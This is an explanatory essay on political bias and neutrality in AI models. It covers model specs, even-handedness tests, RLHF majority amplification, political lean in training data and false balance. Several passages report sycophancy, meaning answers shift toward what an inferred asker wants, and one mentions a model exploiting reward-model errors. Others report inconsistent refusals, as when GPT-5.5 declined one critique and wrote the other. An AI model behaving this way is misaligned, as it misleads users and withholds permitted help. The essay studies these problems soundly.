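| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different models have different leanings | The overall picture is harder to interpret |

Even a cautious technique can bias an answer. In one example, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model avoids the question by replying that schools currently get 30%, the user may think it is recommending 30%. Refusing to answer can also do harm if it stops members of a minority from learning their rights.

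Reasonable pluralism is the closest of the eight to presenting a dispute. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens of a free society will always hold conflicting but reasonable views. Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, but a company that trains a model has to define it, because its raters need to know whether to mark an answer down for leaving a view out.

### Platonic and Liberal rules

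Models often receive the arguments in a dispute with their sources named, so a model that describes the dispute also has to judge how much those sources matter. Loi (2026) reports in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that models rate the same argument differently depending on who supposedly made it. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated two short texts about AI policy on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave an argument about national security a mean score of 0.36 when the request attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when attributed to the College Republicans. The scores for an argument about civil rights were 0.74 and 0.72, respectively.

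A general bias toward one group would have produced a similar gap on both texts. Loi attributes the difference to the model rating arguments lower when they seemed out of character for their supposed author. The evidence supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4o showed little sensitivity in the same study.

In an earlier, less controlled test, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its score for a defence of Germany's limit on public debt when the named author was a Social Democrat, because the argument didn't fit the party's usual position. In another conversation, it raised its score for an argument to reform the limit when the named author was a politician known for opposing debt, on the grounds that the case must be strong if even he accepted it. Either reaction might be sensible, but the model gave no rule for when surprise should count for or against an argument.

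Loi wants developers to write such rules down in what he calls an epistemic constitution, and contrasts two kinds. Platonic rules are based on the idea that there is a correct standard of reasoning which a central authority can certify. Under these rules, the model by default judges an argument on its logic and evidence and ignores who made it. Liberal rules (the term is unrelated to party politics) are based on the idea that nobody has special access to the correct standard, so they protect the conditions under which people can reason together. Loi adapts a test from Thomas Scanlon's moral philosophy, under which a model should form its beliefs in a way that nobody who wants cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject.

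Platonic rules, which ignore who is speaking, work well for a mathematical proof, which anyone competent can check. But models mostly handle claims they can't check, and for those the speaker's identity is evidence. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax may annoy its own supporters, which is some reason to take its argument seriously. Loi would let a model use such evidence as long as it does so openly and treats all sides alike. The model should also keep its trust in the speaker separate from its score for the argument.

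A model that follows liberal rules can still reach conclusions, such as that vaccines don't cause autism. But someone must still judge which objections are reasonable. For example, a campaigner may sincerely claim to want open inquiry while rejecting any method that relies on large medical studies.

### Letting users choose

A company could rule on fewer disputes if each user chose how the model should deliver information. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Epistemic Alignment* that users who want several perspectives, or only reputable sources, currently have to type the request and hope it works. Users also share prompts in online communities. They trust these prompts because of who shared them, with little evidence that the prompts help.

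Clark and colleagues propose proper settings, described by a three-part profile. The first part is a number from 0 to 1 for how the user weighs the risk of believing something false against the risk of missing something true. The second ranks the ways the model could present an answer, and the third lists the aids the user wants, such as citations. The system also has a profile, and there is a problem when the two profiles differ by more than an acceptable limit. The researchers examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and products and found no adequate way to set such preferences and no way to check whether a model had followed them.

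With these settings, a cautious user who asked about the minimum wage might get only the best-established findings, while another user got every serious position. That would partly answer the autonomy objection, because users would decide how to inquire. But a user could also ask to hear only from sources that agree with them. Clark and colleagues recognise the danger of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. They also warn that a model can be too neutral, and want it to help users see how much support each position has. A setting can't determine that level of support, and the company still has to choose a default for people who never open the settings.

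### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, includes a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which the model should not steer users with an agenda and should be objective by default but willing to explore any topic from any perspective. Users can override that default, but the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025), limits what the company itself can change through personalisation and localisation, which should never override anything above the lowest level of rule except to comply with the law.

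The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes rules organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Objectivity is still the default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess that they want one. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

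Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly.

Both companies therefore promise balance on some questions and a straight answer on others. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This bears on the boundary between the two kinds of question, because a model must decide that a premise is false before correcting it.

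### What the tests measure

Anthropic's test, released in November 2025, gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides of a dispute and checks whether it treats them alike. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* lists scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

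OpenAI's October 2025 test scores individual answers for five kinds of bias, such as giving one side more coverage or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

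In June 2026, the Washington Post tested whether chatbots presented one side or both sides of controversial political questions. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives figures for several other chatbots, including one from Gab, a right-wing social network.

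| Chatbot | Left-leaning argument only | Right-leaning argument only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |

Mediaite calls Grok one of the two most balanced chatbots, although it gave both sides only about a quarter of the time. Its one-sided answers were split fairly evenly between left and right, but that overall balance is little help to someone who asks a single question. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* points out that on trans rights, for example, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, which matches Elon Musk's public position. The Post's figures don't show whether the one-sided answers were accurate, and whether honest answers must lean left is a separate argument.

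Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a larger test in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three faults, so it doesn't show how many answers were biased.

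### Training a model to be consistent

An answer can include both sides and still favour one of them. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for bias that appears only when one compares answers. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

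In one test, models had to argue for and against each topic in 50 pairs, such as Obama and Reagan. One score measured whether the tone and framing were the same for both topics in a pair, and the other measured how directly the model helped. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average among the leading models, with 47% for consistent tone and 88% for helpfulness. GPT-5.5 got 38% and 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides 93% of the time in the Post's test, scored only 41% for consistent tone.

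Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. For part of the training, another model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample on the same topic. An answer halfway between the samples earned the highest reward for balance. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so evasive answers earned little. Consistency of tone rose from 21% to 62% and helpfulness from 52% to 95%. On Anthropic's paired requests, training raised the model's score from 82% to 98%, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5 and 53% for Grok 4.3.

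Phan and colleagues count uniform caution as a failure, including the habit of presenting both sides without resolving anything. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, tone became more consistent but helpfulness fell by about as much. Their prompts told the models to take a side, however, which limits what the result shows about presenting disputes. A student who asks for an essay against gun control should get one, and a two-sided answer would be unhelpful. It doesn't follow that a model should take a side when someone asks whether gun control is a good idea.

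The result of the training also depends on the samples. If the left-leaning sample is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint moves to the right, and the model learns to treat that point as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the midpoint isn't necessarily where most people agree, and there is no particular reason to think it is true either.

### False balance

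The main objection to presenting disputes is false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural causes explain it, although climate scientists mostly agreed by then that humans were contributing.

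Readers may misjudge how divided experts are even when they have the correct numbers. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told people how many economists were on each side of various issues, and some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the lopsided issues from the evenly divided ones than those who saw only the numbers. A model that gives one paragraph to each side might have a similar effect.

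Maximum equal approval offers no protection here. In another invented survey, a clear answer about autism gets approval from 90% of people who think vaccines are safe and 10% of those who doubt it. A two-sided answer gets 55% from both groups. Both answers are on the frontier, and the rule selects the two-sided one. Stray and colleagues limited their study to disputes about values for this sort of reason. They asked, for instance, whether people favoured carbon taxes, not whether the climate was changing. They suspect that requiring approval from both sides would also encourage accuracy on factual questions, but they haven't tested this.

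Some people complain of false balance even on questions of values. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". Complaints like this don't prove that an answer was unbalanced, since people who feel strongly often think the other side has no case.

The earlier calculation of how reliable a trainer must be can also be used to estimate the harm from false balance. An evenly balanced answer leaves an undecided user's error at 0.25. A firm verdict with a 99% chance of being right would cut that error to about 0.01, which is 0.24 lower than with the balanced answer. A firm verdict with only a 60% chance of being right would raise it to about 0.36, which is 0.11 higher. With these numbers, false balance on a settled question does about twice as much damage as false confidence on an open one.

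The most defensible way for a model to present a dispute is to report how much support each side has. It could say that economists are divided on the minimum wage and that nearly every researcher who has studied vaccines and autism rejects a link. But most readers will rightly treat the statement about vaccines as a verdict.

### Which questions deserve balance

Teachers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), by the philosopher of education Michael Hand, compares three criteria for deciding which topics to present to students as open. The behavioural criterion is that people in fact disagree about the topic. The political criterion, which applies to moral questions, is that the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal basic rights, don't settle the question. The epistemic criterion, which Hand takes from Robert Dearden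 and defends, is that people can reasonably hold contrary views on the topic.

Hand mainly argues that education should teach students to believe what the reasons support. A teacher who presents a settled question as open misrepresents those reasons to students, however many people disagree. The same argument applies to a chatbot, at least when a user wants to know what the evidence shows.

Whether the minimum wage reduces employment is controversial by both criteria, because economists disagree about it and have good reasons to. Whether vaccines are linked to autism is controversial by the behavioural criterion, since part of the public still believes they are, but settled by the epistemic criterion. Applying the epistemic criterion to the death penalty requires someone to judge the moral arguments. Hand considers some moral questions settled. He has argued that teachers should teach as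 settled that homosexuality isn't wrong, because the arguments that it is wrong fail. Some religious parents would see this as the kind of ruling that balance was supposed to avoid.

A company that applied the behavioural criterion by running a survey would still have to judge whom to ask and how much disagreement is enough. Evolution might be controversial in one country and not in another. The criterion also rewards anyone who creates disagreement on purpose, so a manufacturer could make the dangers of its product "controversial" by paying to spread enough doubt about them.

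The epistemic criterion is harder to exploit in this way but easier to misapply, because it depends on someone judging the evidence well. Facebook consulted health experts in February 2021 and still treated the origin of Covid-19 as settled. If an AI company made the same mistake, its model would present both sides fairly on questions the company considered open, but not on this one.

A company that classifies a question as open or settled has already made a ruling, and testers make similar rulings. Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that they thought depended on values. Phan and colleagues paired socialism with capitalism, and gun control with Second Amendment rights, assuming that each pair deserves similar treatment.

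Deciding whether experts disagree on a factual question is easier than deciding the answer, and the decision is easier to check. A company can find out that economists disagree about whether the minimum wage reduces employment without knowing whether it does, and anyone who doubts the disagreement can survey the economists or read their studies. A survey couldn't show whether the death penalty is an open question, because moral philosophers don't have the authority over it that vaccine researchers have over vaccines. A company that tells its model to present both sides of the death penalty debate is relying on its own judgment that both positions are reasonable.

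## Do truth labels and preference data carry a political viewpoint?

A company may decide fairly which questions are open and still train a model that favours one side on them. The model learns from truth labels and preference data, which could favour the left or the right without anyone intending it. Critics would then have grounds to say that accuracy training spreads a political viewpoint under the name of truth. Defenders could answer that a model trained on the truth will agree more often with whichever side is right more often. The disagreement is about where a model's political lean comes from and whether it consists of mistakes.

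### How a majority becomes the only answer

Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a number, its reward, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If *d* is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

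This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. If 70% of raters prefer A, the reward gap *d* is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model therefore still retains information about the minority, since a gap of 0.85 means that three in ten raters disagreed.

The minority can disappear at the next step, when the company uses the rewards to train the language model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that if training aimed only for the highest reward, the model would always give A, even if raters had split 51 to 49. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which also makes it harder for the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training then aims for the highest value of

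average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β is the weight of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best possible result has an exact form. The trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward / β).

If A and B are the only two answers and raters prefer A by 70 to 30, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). The table applies this formula.

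| Penalty weight (β) | A's share if both answers start equal | A's share if A starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.9% |

If the starting model favors neither answer, a penalty weight of 1 keeps the raters' split. With a weight of 0.2, the model gives the minority's answer only 1.4% of the time. The last column shows that the starting model's lean persists under a heavy penalty, but the raters' majority outweighs it under a light one. In practice the penalty is light. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a split of 80 to 20 becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

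Minority views can also be lost earlier, if the company records only the majority's verdict on each pair of answers. Truth labels taken from a reference source also leave out minority views, because there is no disagreement among raters to record.

Amplifying the majority view among raters is often useful. Raters disagree partly because they get tired or misread things, and Slocum and colleagues note that following the majority removes this random error. A company would want its model to say nearly every time that vaccines don't cause autism, even if a tenth of its raters made a mistake. But on the death penalty, amplification could make a model nearly always give one side's answer because a modest majority of a few hundred raters preferred it.

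The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Developers may stop earlier, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. A model can also write a third answer that describes both positions, and if raters like that answer best, training will amplify it instead. Both research teams propose changes to the penalty that would let a model reproduce its raters' split, though Slocum and colleagues found that quality suffered when they increased variety too much. Even a model that matched its raters perfectly would reproduce only the split among the people the company had hired, and whom it should hire is a separate question.

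### Whose opinions the models match

A 70/30 split matters politically only if it follows political lines. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out whether it does. The study gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and compared each model's spread of answers with the spread in each of 60 groups of Americans.

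OpenAI's base model davinci matched the views of liberals and conservatives equally well, scoring 0.77 with each group on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives. Across the study, models trained on human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people than base models were.

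But text-davinci-003 matched both political groups worse than davinci did. Any large group has mixed opinions, so a model that nearly always picks the same option can't match one well. For example, text-davinci-003 gave President Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. The formula for a light penalty predicts this kind of result, although Santurkar and colleagues didn't test the cause. These models are long out of date, and even the generally liberal ones gave conservative answers about religion.

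Preference data affects a language model through a reward model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) ran a similar comparison on seven open reward models, converting their scores for each survey option into probabilities. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and they matched people with more extreme political views less well. When groups were ranked by how closely the models matched them, the order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

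This is close to the reverse of the educated, wealthy profile that Santurkar and colleagues found. The reason may be partly technical, because a reward model that gives every option a similar score will appear to have evenly spread opinions, and so will best match groups whose members disagree a lot. Elle gathered most of the data in late 2024 and couldn't test large companies' private reward models. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that preference data always carries the views of educated liberals.

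A reward model can also inherit values from the language model that developers normally build it from, in addition to those in the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. In one case, a developer had used the same preference data on both. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

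The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The difference appeared again and was hard to remove with more training. They measured concern with achievement and with relationships rather than political leaning, but two companies could evidently buy the same labels and get reward models that score the same answer differently.

### A lean in the training text

If base models bring their own values, a political lean could come from the text they learned to predict. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of the open model families OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, then used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

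| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main web text | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, filtered text used later | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, web text | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, mixed text | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, example conversations for post-training | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

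More than 90% of every collection was neutral. When checked against human judgments of news articles, the sorting method missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

The researchers then asked the models about 239 policy statements from voting-advice services in seven European countries and compared the answers with the positions in the documents. The average correlation across eight policy areas, such as migration and the welfare state, was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished version, although on two of the eight issues its lean was too weak to distinguish from no lean. Most of the pattern was therefore present before raters or truth labels had influenced the model.

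That conflicts with a common view that the lean comes from post-training. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, holds that post-training appears to introduce political bias and that base models don't simply absorb it from internet text. There is good evidence for this in the related area of geopolitical preferences. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares base and finished models from seven laboratories. In six of the seven, post-training moved the model towards the side of the developer's own country or region, and the base models were often much more neutral.

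Both findings could be right, since preferring one country to another is different from preferring higher welfare spending. Base models are also hard to question because they continue text instead of following instructions, so tests may understate their lean. OLMo 3's base model most likely already had a political lean that post-training strengthened, because the post-training data contained fewer political documents but a more lopsided mix of them.

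Ceron and colleagues caution that a correlation doesn't show that changing the text would change the model. They also had data from every stage for only one model family, OLMo 3. And a left-leaning document can be accurate. A report that argued for cutting emissions because sea levels are rising would probably count as left-leaning, even if every sentence in it were true. The researchers want developers to publish what their data contains, but they don't ask for equal numbers of left and right documents.

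### Training on plain facts

Ordinary preference data mixes truth with politeness, safety and taste, and a political lean could come from any of them. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of truth. They first tested three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher on average. They then trained new reward models only on true and false statements.

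The researchers used four datasets. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, FEVER contains claims based on Wikipedia, and SciQ consists of science questions. The fourth contains 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Gemini. Before training, they searched the datasets for political content and removed what they found, which was about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the others. SciQ, for instance, had 35 examples about climate change.

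They trained three sizes of Pythia on each dataset and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times with different portions of the data. To measure political lean, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

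A reward model trained on science questions gave higher scores to one side's opinions about trade unions, even though nobody had labelled any political opinions true or false in its training data.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations, hidden political content and style. They had already removed the little political content they could find. Style could matter if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", because a reward model might then penalise the word rather than the opinion. The researchers trained a very simple model that registers only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, so style may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its scores were not clearly related to those of the larger models. The researchers did not determine the cause.

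The left lean may come from the base model, Pythia. Ceron and colleagues counted about 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in its training data. Left-leaning positions may have appeared more often than right-leaning ones in the kinds of writing that state established facts, such as encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers. Rewarding factual statements could then also raise the scores of left-leaning ones. Researchers could test this by using the same truth labels with base models trained on different text.

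The left lean also varied by topic. In the reward models trained on truth, it was strongest on labour unions and much weaker on climate change, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty. In the reward models trained on ordinary preferences, it was strongest on climate change and animal rights. No fact about chemistry or Wikipedia's subjects implies that unions are good or that the state should execute murderers, so the truth-trained models must have learned something other than truth as well.

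The study has limits. GPT-3.5 may have written more plausible or more moderate statements for one side, which the researchers acknowledge. The reward models were small, and nobody used them to train a chatbot. The pairs also weren't matched for truth. In some pairs, the left-leaning statement may have been true and the right-leaning one false, so scoring the left-leaning statement higher could be correct in some cases and mistaken in others.

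### Whether honest and harmless models must lean left

Hagendorff thinks successful training should produce a left lean. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, harmless and honest, and Hagendorff argues that a harmless and honest model must lean left. If so, people who call the lean a defect are in effect objecting to harmlessness and honesty. The argument has one premise about harm and another about facts, and each needs separate support.

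The premise about harm draws on psychological research on moral values. People on the left tend to care most about preventing harm and about fairness, while people on the right also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Developers' guidelines cover hate speech, harassment and discrimination at length, but Hagendorff finds no instruction in them to honour tradition or authority. A model that follows such guidelines will tend towards progressive moral reasoning.

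This may well be true of much post-training, but it doesn't defend accuracy training. Nobody can look up whether loyalty matters as much as fairness. A company that includes fairness in its guidelines and leaves out loyalty has adopted a moral outlook, which is roughly what its critics say. The lean is also avoidable, since a company could add loyalty and respect for tradition to its guidelines and still forbid its model to help anyone commit a crime.

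Hagendorff uses "honesty" to mean giving factually correct answers, which is also what accuracy means for truth labels. A model trained for honesty in this sense will correct people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines. Such denial is more common on the far right, so the model will seem biased to some people there just because it follows the evidence. False balance might make the model look neutral, but would make it less truthful.

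On those questions Hagendorff is right, and a company shouldn't change a truth label because one party dislikes the answer. But a few examples can't show that the facts favour the left overall, because the balance depends on which questions one counts. For instance, most economists doubt that rent control, which has more supporters on the left, has improved the supply of affordable housing. Where the evidence is divided, as it is on the minimum wage, a model that followed it closely wouldn't lean either way.

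Hagendorff also cites the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, and suggests that truthful models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate. The experiment fits that explanation badly, because the researchers had removed the climate examples from the training data and the resulting models leaned much further left on labour unions, where there is no comparable consensus.

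### When the facts lean

A model that favours one side's claims might be accurate or mistaken. To tell which, researchers need questions on which the two sides expect different answers and the correct answer is now known. Lee, Yun and colleagues assembled a large set of such questions in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026).

The study began with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding is that one thing raised another, lowered it, had no significant effect on it or had mixed effects. Without seeing the results, four language models judged what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. If a government raises the minimum wage, for example, the supporter of free markets would expect employment to fall and the supporter of intervention would expect it not to fall. The two expectations differed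 on 1,056 findings. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126, and each accepted more than 93% of the classifications.

In 878 of the contested cases, the published result matched one side's expectation. The intervention side was right in 507 (57.7%) and the market side in 371. Twenty models predicted each study's result from a description of its setting, and seventeen were more accurate when the intervention side was right.

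| Model | Accuracy when the intervention side was right | Accuracy when the market side was right |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |

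The gap was widest in healthcare, at 20 percentage points, and only 1 point in trade. More recent models tended to have smaller gaps or slight ones in the other direction.

This looks like bias, but an unbiased model could produce much of it. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two possible answers and that a model knows 30% of them. It guesses the rest, and picks the intervention side 57.7% of the time because that side is right 57.7% of the time. Its accuracy would be

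0.3 + 0.7 × 0.577 ≈ 70.4% when the intervention side is right, and

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.423 ≈ 59.6% when the market side is right.

The 20 models actually averaged 70.3% and 59.8%. A reasonable expectation based on how such questions usually turn out could therefore account for nearly the whole gap.

Lee and colleagues also compared 352 findings from each side that were about equally difficult, and the gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5. That makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a sound prior that the intervention side is more often right, because such a prior would still affect the model's answers on a balanced sample.

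The direction of the mistakes is more informative. The imaginary guesser would wrongly choose the intervention side about 150 times (371 × 0.7 × 0.577) and the market side about 150 times (507 × 0.7 × 0.423), so its errors would be balanced. In every 100 errors, the real closed models made about 2 more towards intervention than towards the market, and the open models made about 7 more. The part of the gap that a sound prior can't explain therefore seems small, and it is mostly found in open models.

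Post-training skewed errors further towards intervention in the two models tested both before and after it. The base version of Qwen 3-8B made about 2 more errors towards intervention per 100, and the post-trained version made about 17 more. Its accuracy on contested questions still rose by 11 points.

Even a sound prior can mislead a user. Someone who asks about a particular state's minimum wage rise probably wants to know what researchers found there, and may mistake a guess for a finding. A model can avoid this by making clear that its answer is based on how similar cases turned out.

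All these figures treat published findings as the correct answers, but those findings may not be neutral. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of what to study, and of which results to publish, could have skewed the record. Suppose the two sides were right equally often, but journals published more findings that supported the intervention side. A model with no lean that knew 30% of the published results and guessed evenly on the rest would make about 130 errors towards intervention and 177 towards the market, so it would appear to favour the market.

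That makes the Claude results hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 erred more often towards the market than towards intervention, which could mean that the model has a slight bias or that it follows a slanted literature slightly less closely. Peer-reviewed findings are still a better standard than raters' hunches, and probably the best one available for 878 questions. But each finding describes one policy in one place, and a model could predict all of them correctly without settling the general dispute about the minimum wage.

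### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers would first need a better measure of political lean, because models' answers to the usual questionnaires vary with what the asker says about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models these questionnaires and changed only the asker's self-description. On 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time when the asker gave no self-description. That figure fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

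The researchers also asked the models what the asker wanted to hear. When the asker had given no identity, the models named the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time, and when told to describe the asker, they almost always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. Part of the lean on such questionnaires may therefore come from sycophancy towards an imagined academic. Törnberg and Schimmel don't dismiss the default lean as an illusion, but a single questionnaire can't show how a model will answer a conservative user. Sycophancy is less likely to explain the results of Fulay and colleagues, whose reward models scored statements without an asker.

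To find the source of a political lean, researchers would have to change one part of training at a time. They could have a left-leaning panel and a right-leaning panel separately label answers to the same factual questions, then train the same base model on each set of labels. Any political difference between the two finished models would come from the labels. To test the effect of the earlier training text, researchers could instead apply one set of labels to several base models that had learned from text with different political mixes. Christian and colleagues have already run this second kind of experiment for love and freedom, but not for left and right.

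Both experiments would need a test that distinguishes political lean from factual error. The companies' tests of even-handedness compare how a model treats the two sides, without checking which claims are true. A better test would contain equal numbers of true claims unwelcome to the left and true claims unwelcome to the right, chosen by people from both sides before they saw any model's answers.

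The best test questions would be about studies that haven't finished yet, because no model could have memorised their results. Some journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows its result, which removes one way for the literature to become slanted. Researchers could ask the model for probabilities instead of verdicts and check how well calibrated they were. A biased model would assign higher probabilities to one side's predictions than the results later justified.

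No experiment can show which side is right in the moral dispute about the death penalty, so the facts can't justify a model favoring either one. If preference data consistently rewards one side's conclusion, it carries that side's viewpoint, no matter how large a majority of raters shared it.

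## Should people take a model's word, and do they?

A political lean in a model's answers matters more if people believe the answers without checking them. AI models have a very large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 2026, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In October 2026, Google's parent company Alphabet said its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. The figures cover different periods, and adding them would probably count many people twice.

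People who talk to chatbots about politics mostly want practical help. In the political conversations examined in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5% of users' messages were for finding information, writing or working with documents. But people are most likely to take a model's word for something when they are looking it up.

### Trust by default or trust for a reason

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. David Hume argued in 1748 that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. On his view, a hearer needs reasons beyond the speaker's word, such as a good track record. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. On his view, a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it.

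Reid's followers point out that children believe their parents long before they can check anyone's record, and that adults have checked very few of the reports they rely on. Hume's followers reply that trusting by default makes people easy to fool.

Reid's argument is hard to extend to chatbots because it depends on the fact that people find it easier to tell the truth than to lie. A base model has no such tendency. Accuracy training might supply a substitute, but users would need some reason to think the training had worked, so they would still need the track record that Hume requires. Regular users have seen a model's code run and its recipes turn out well, but they have almost no such record for its claims about the minimum wage.

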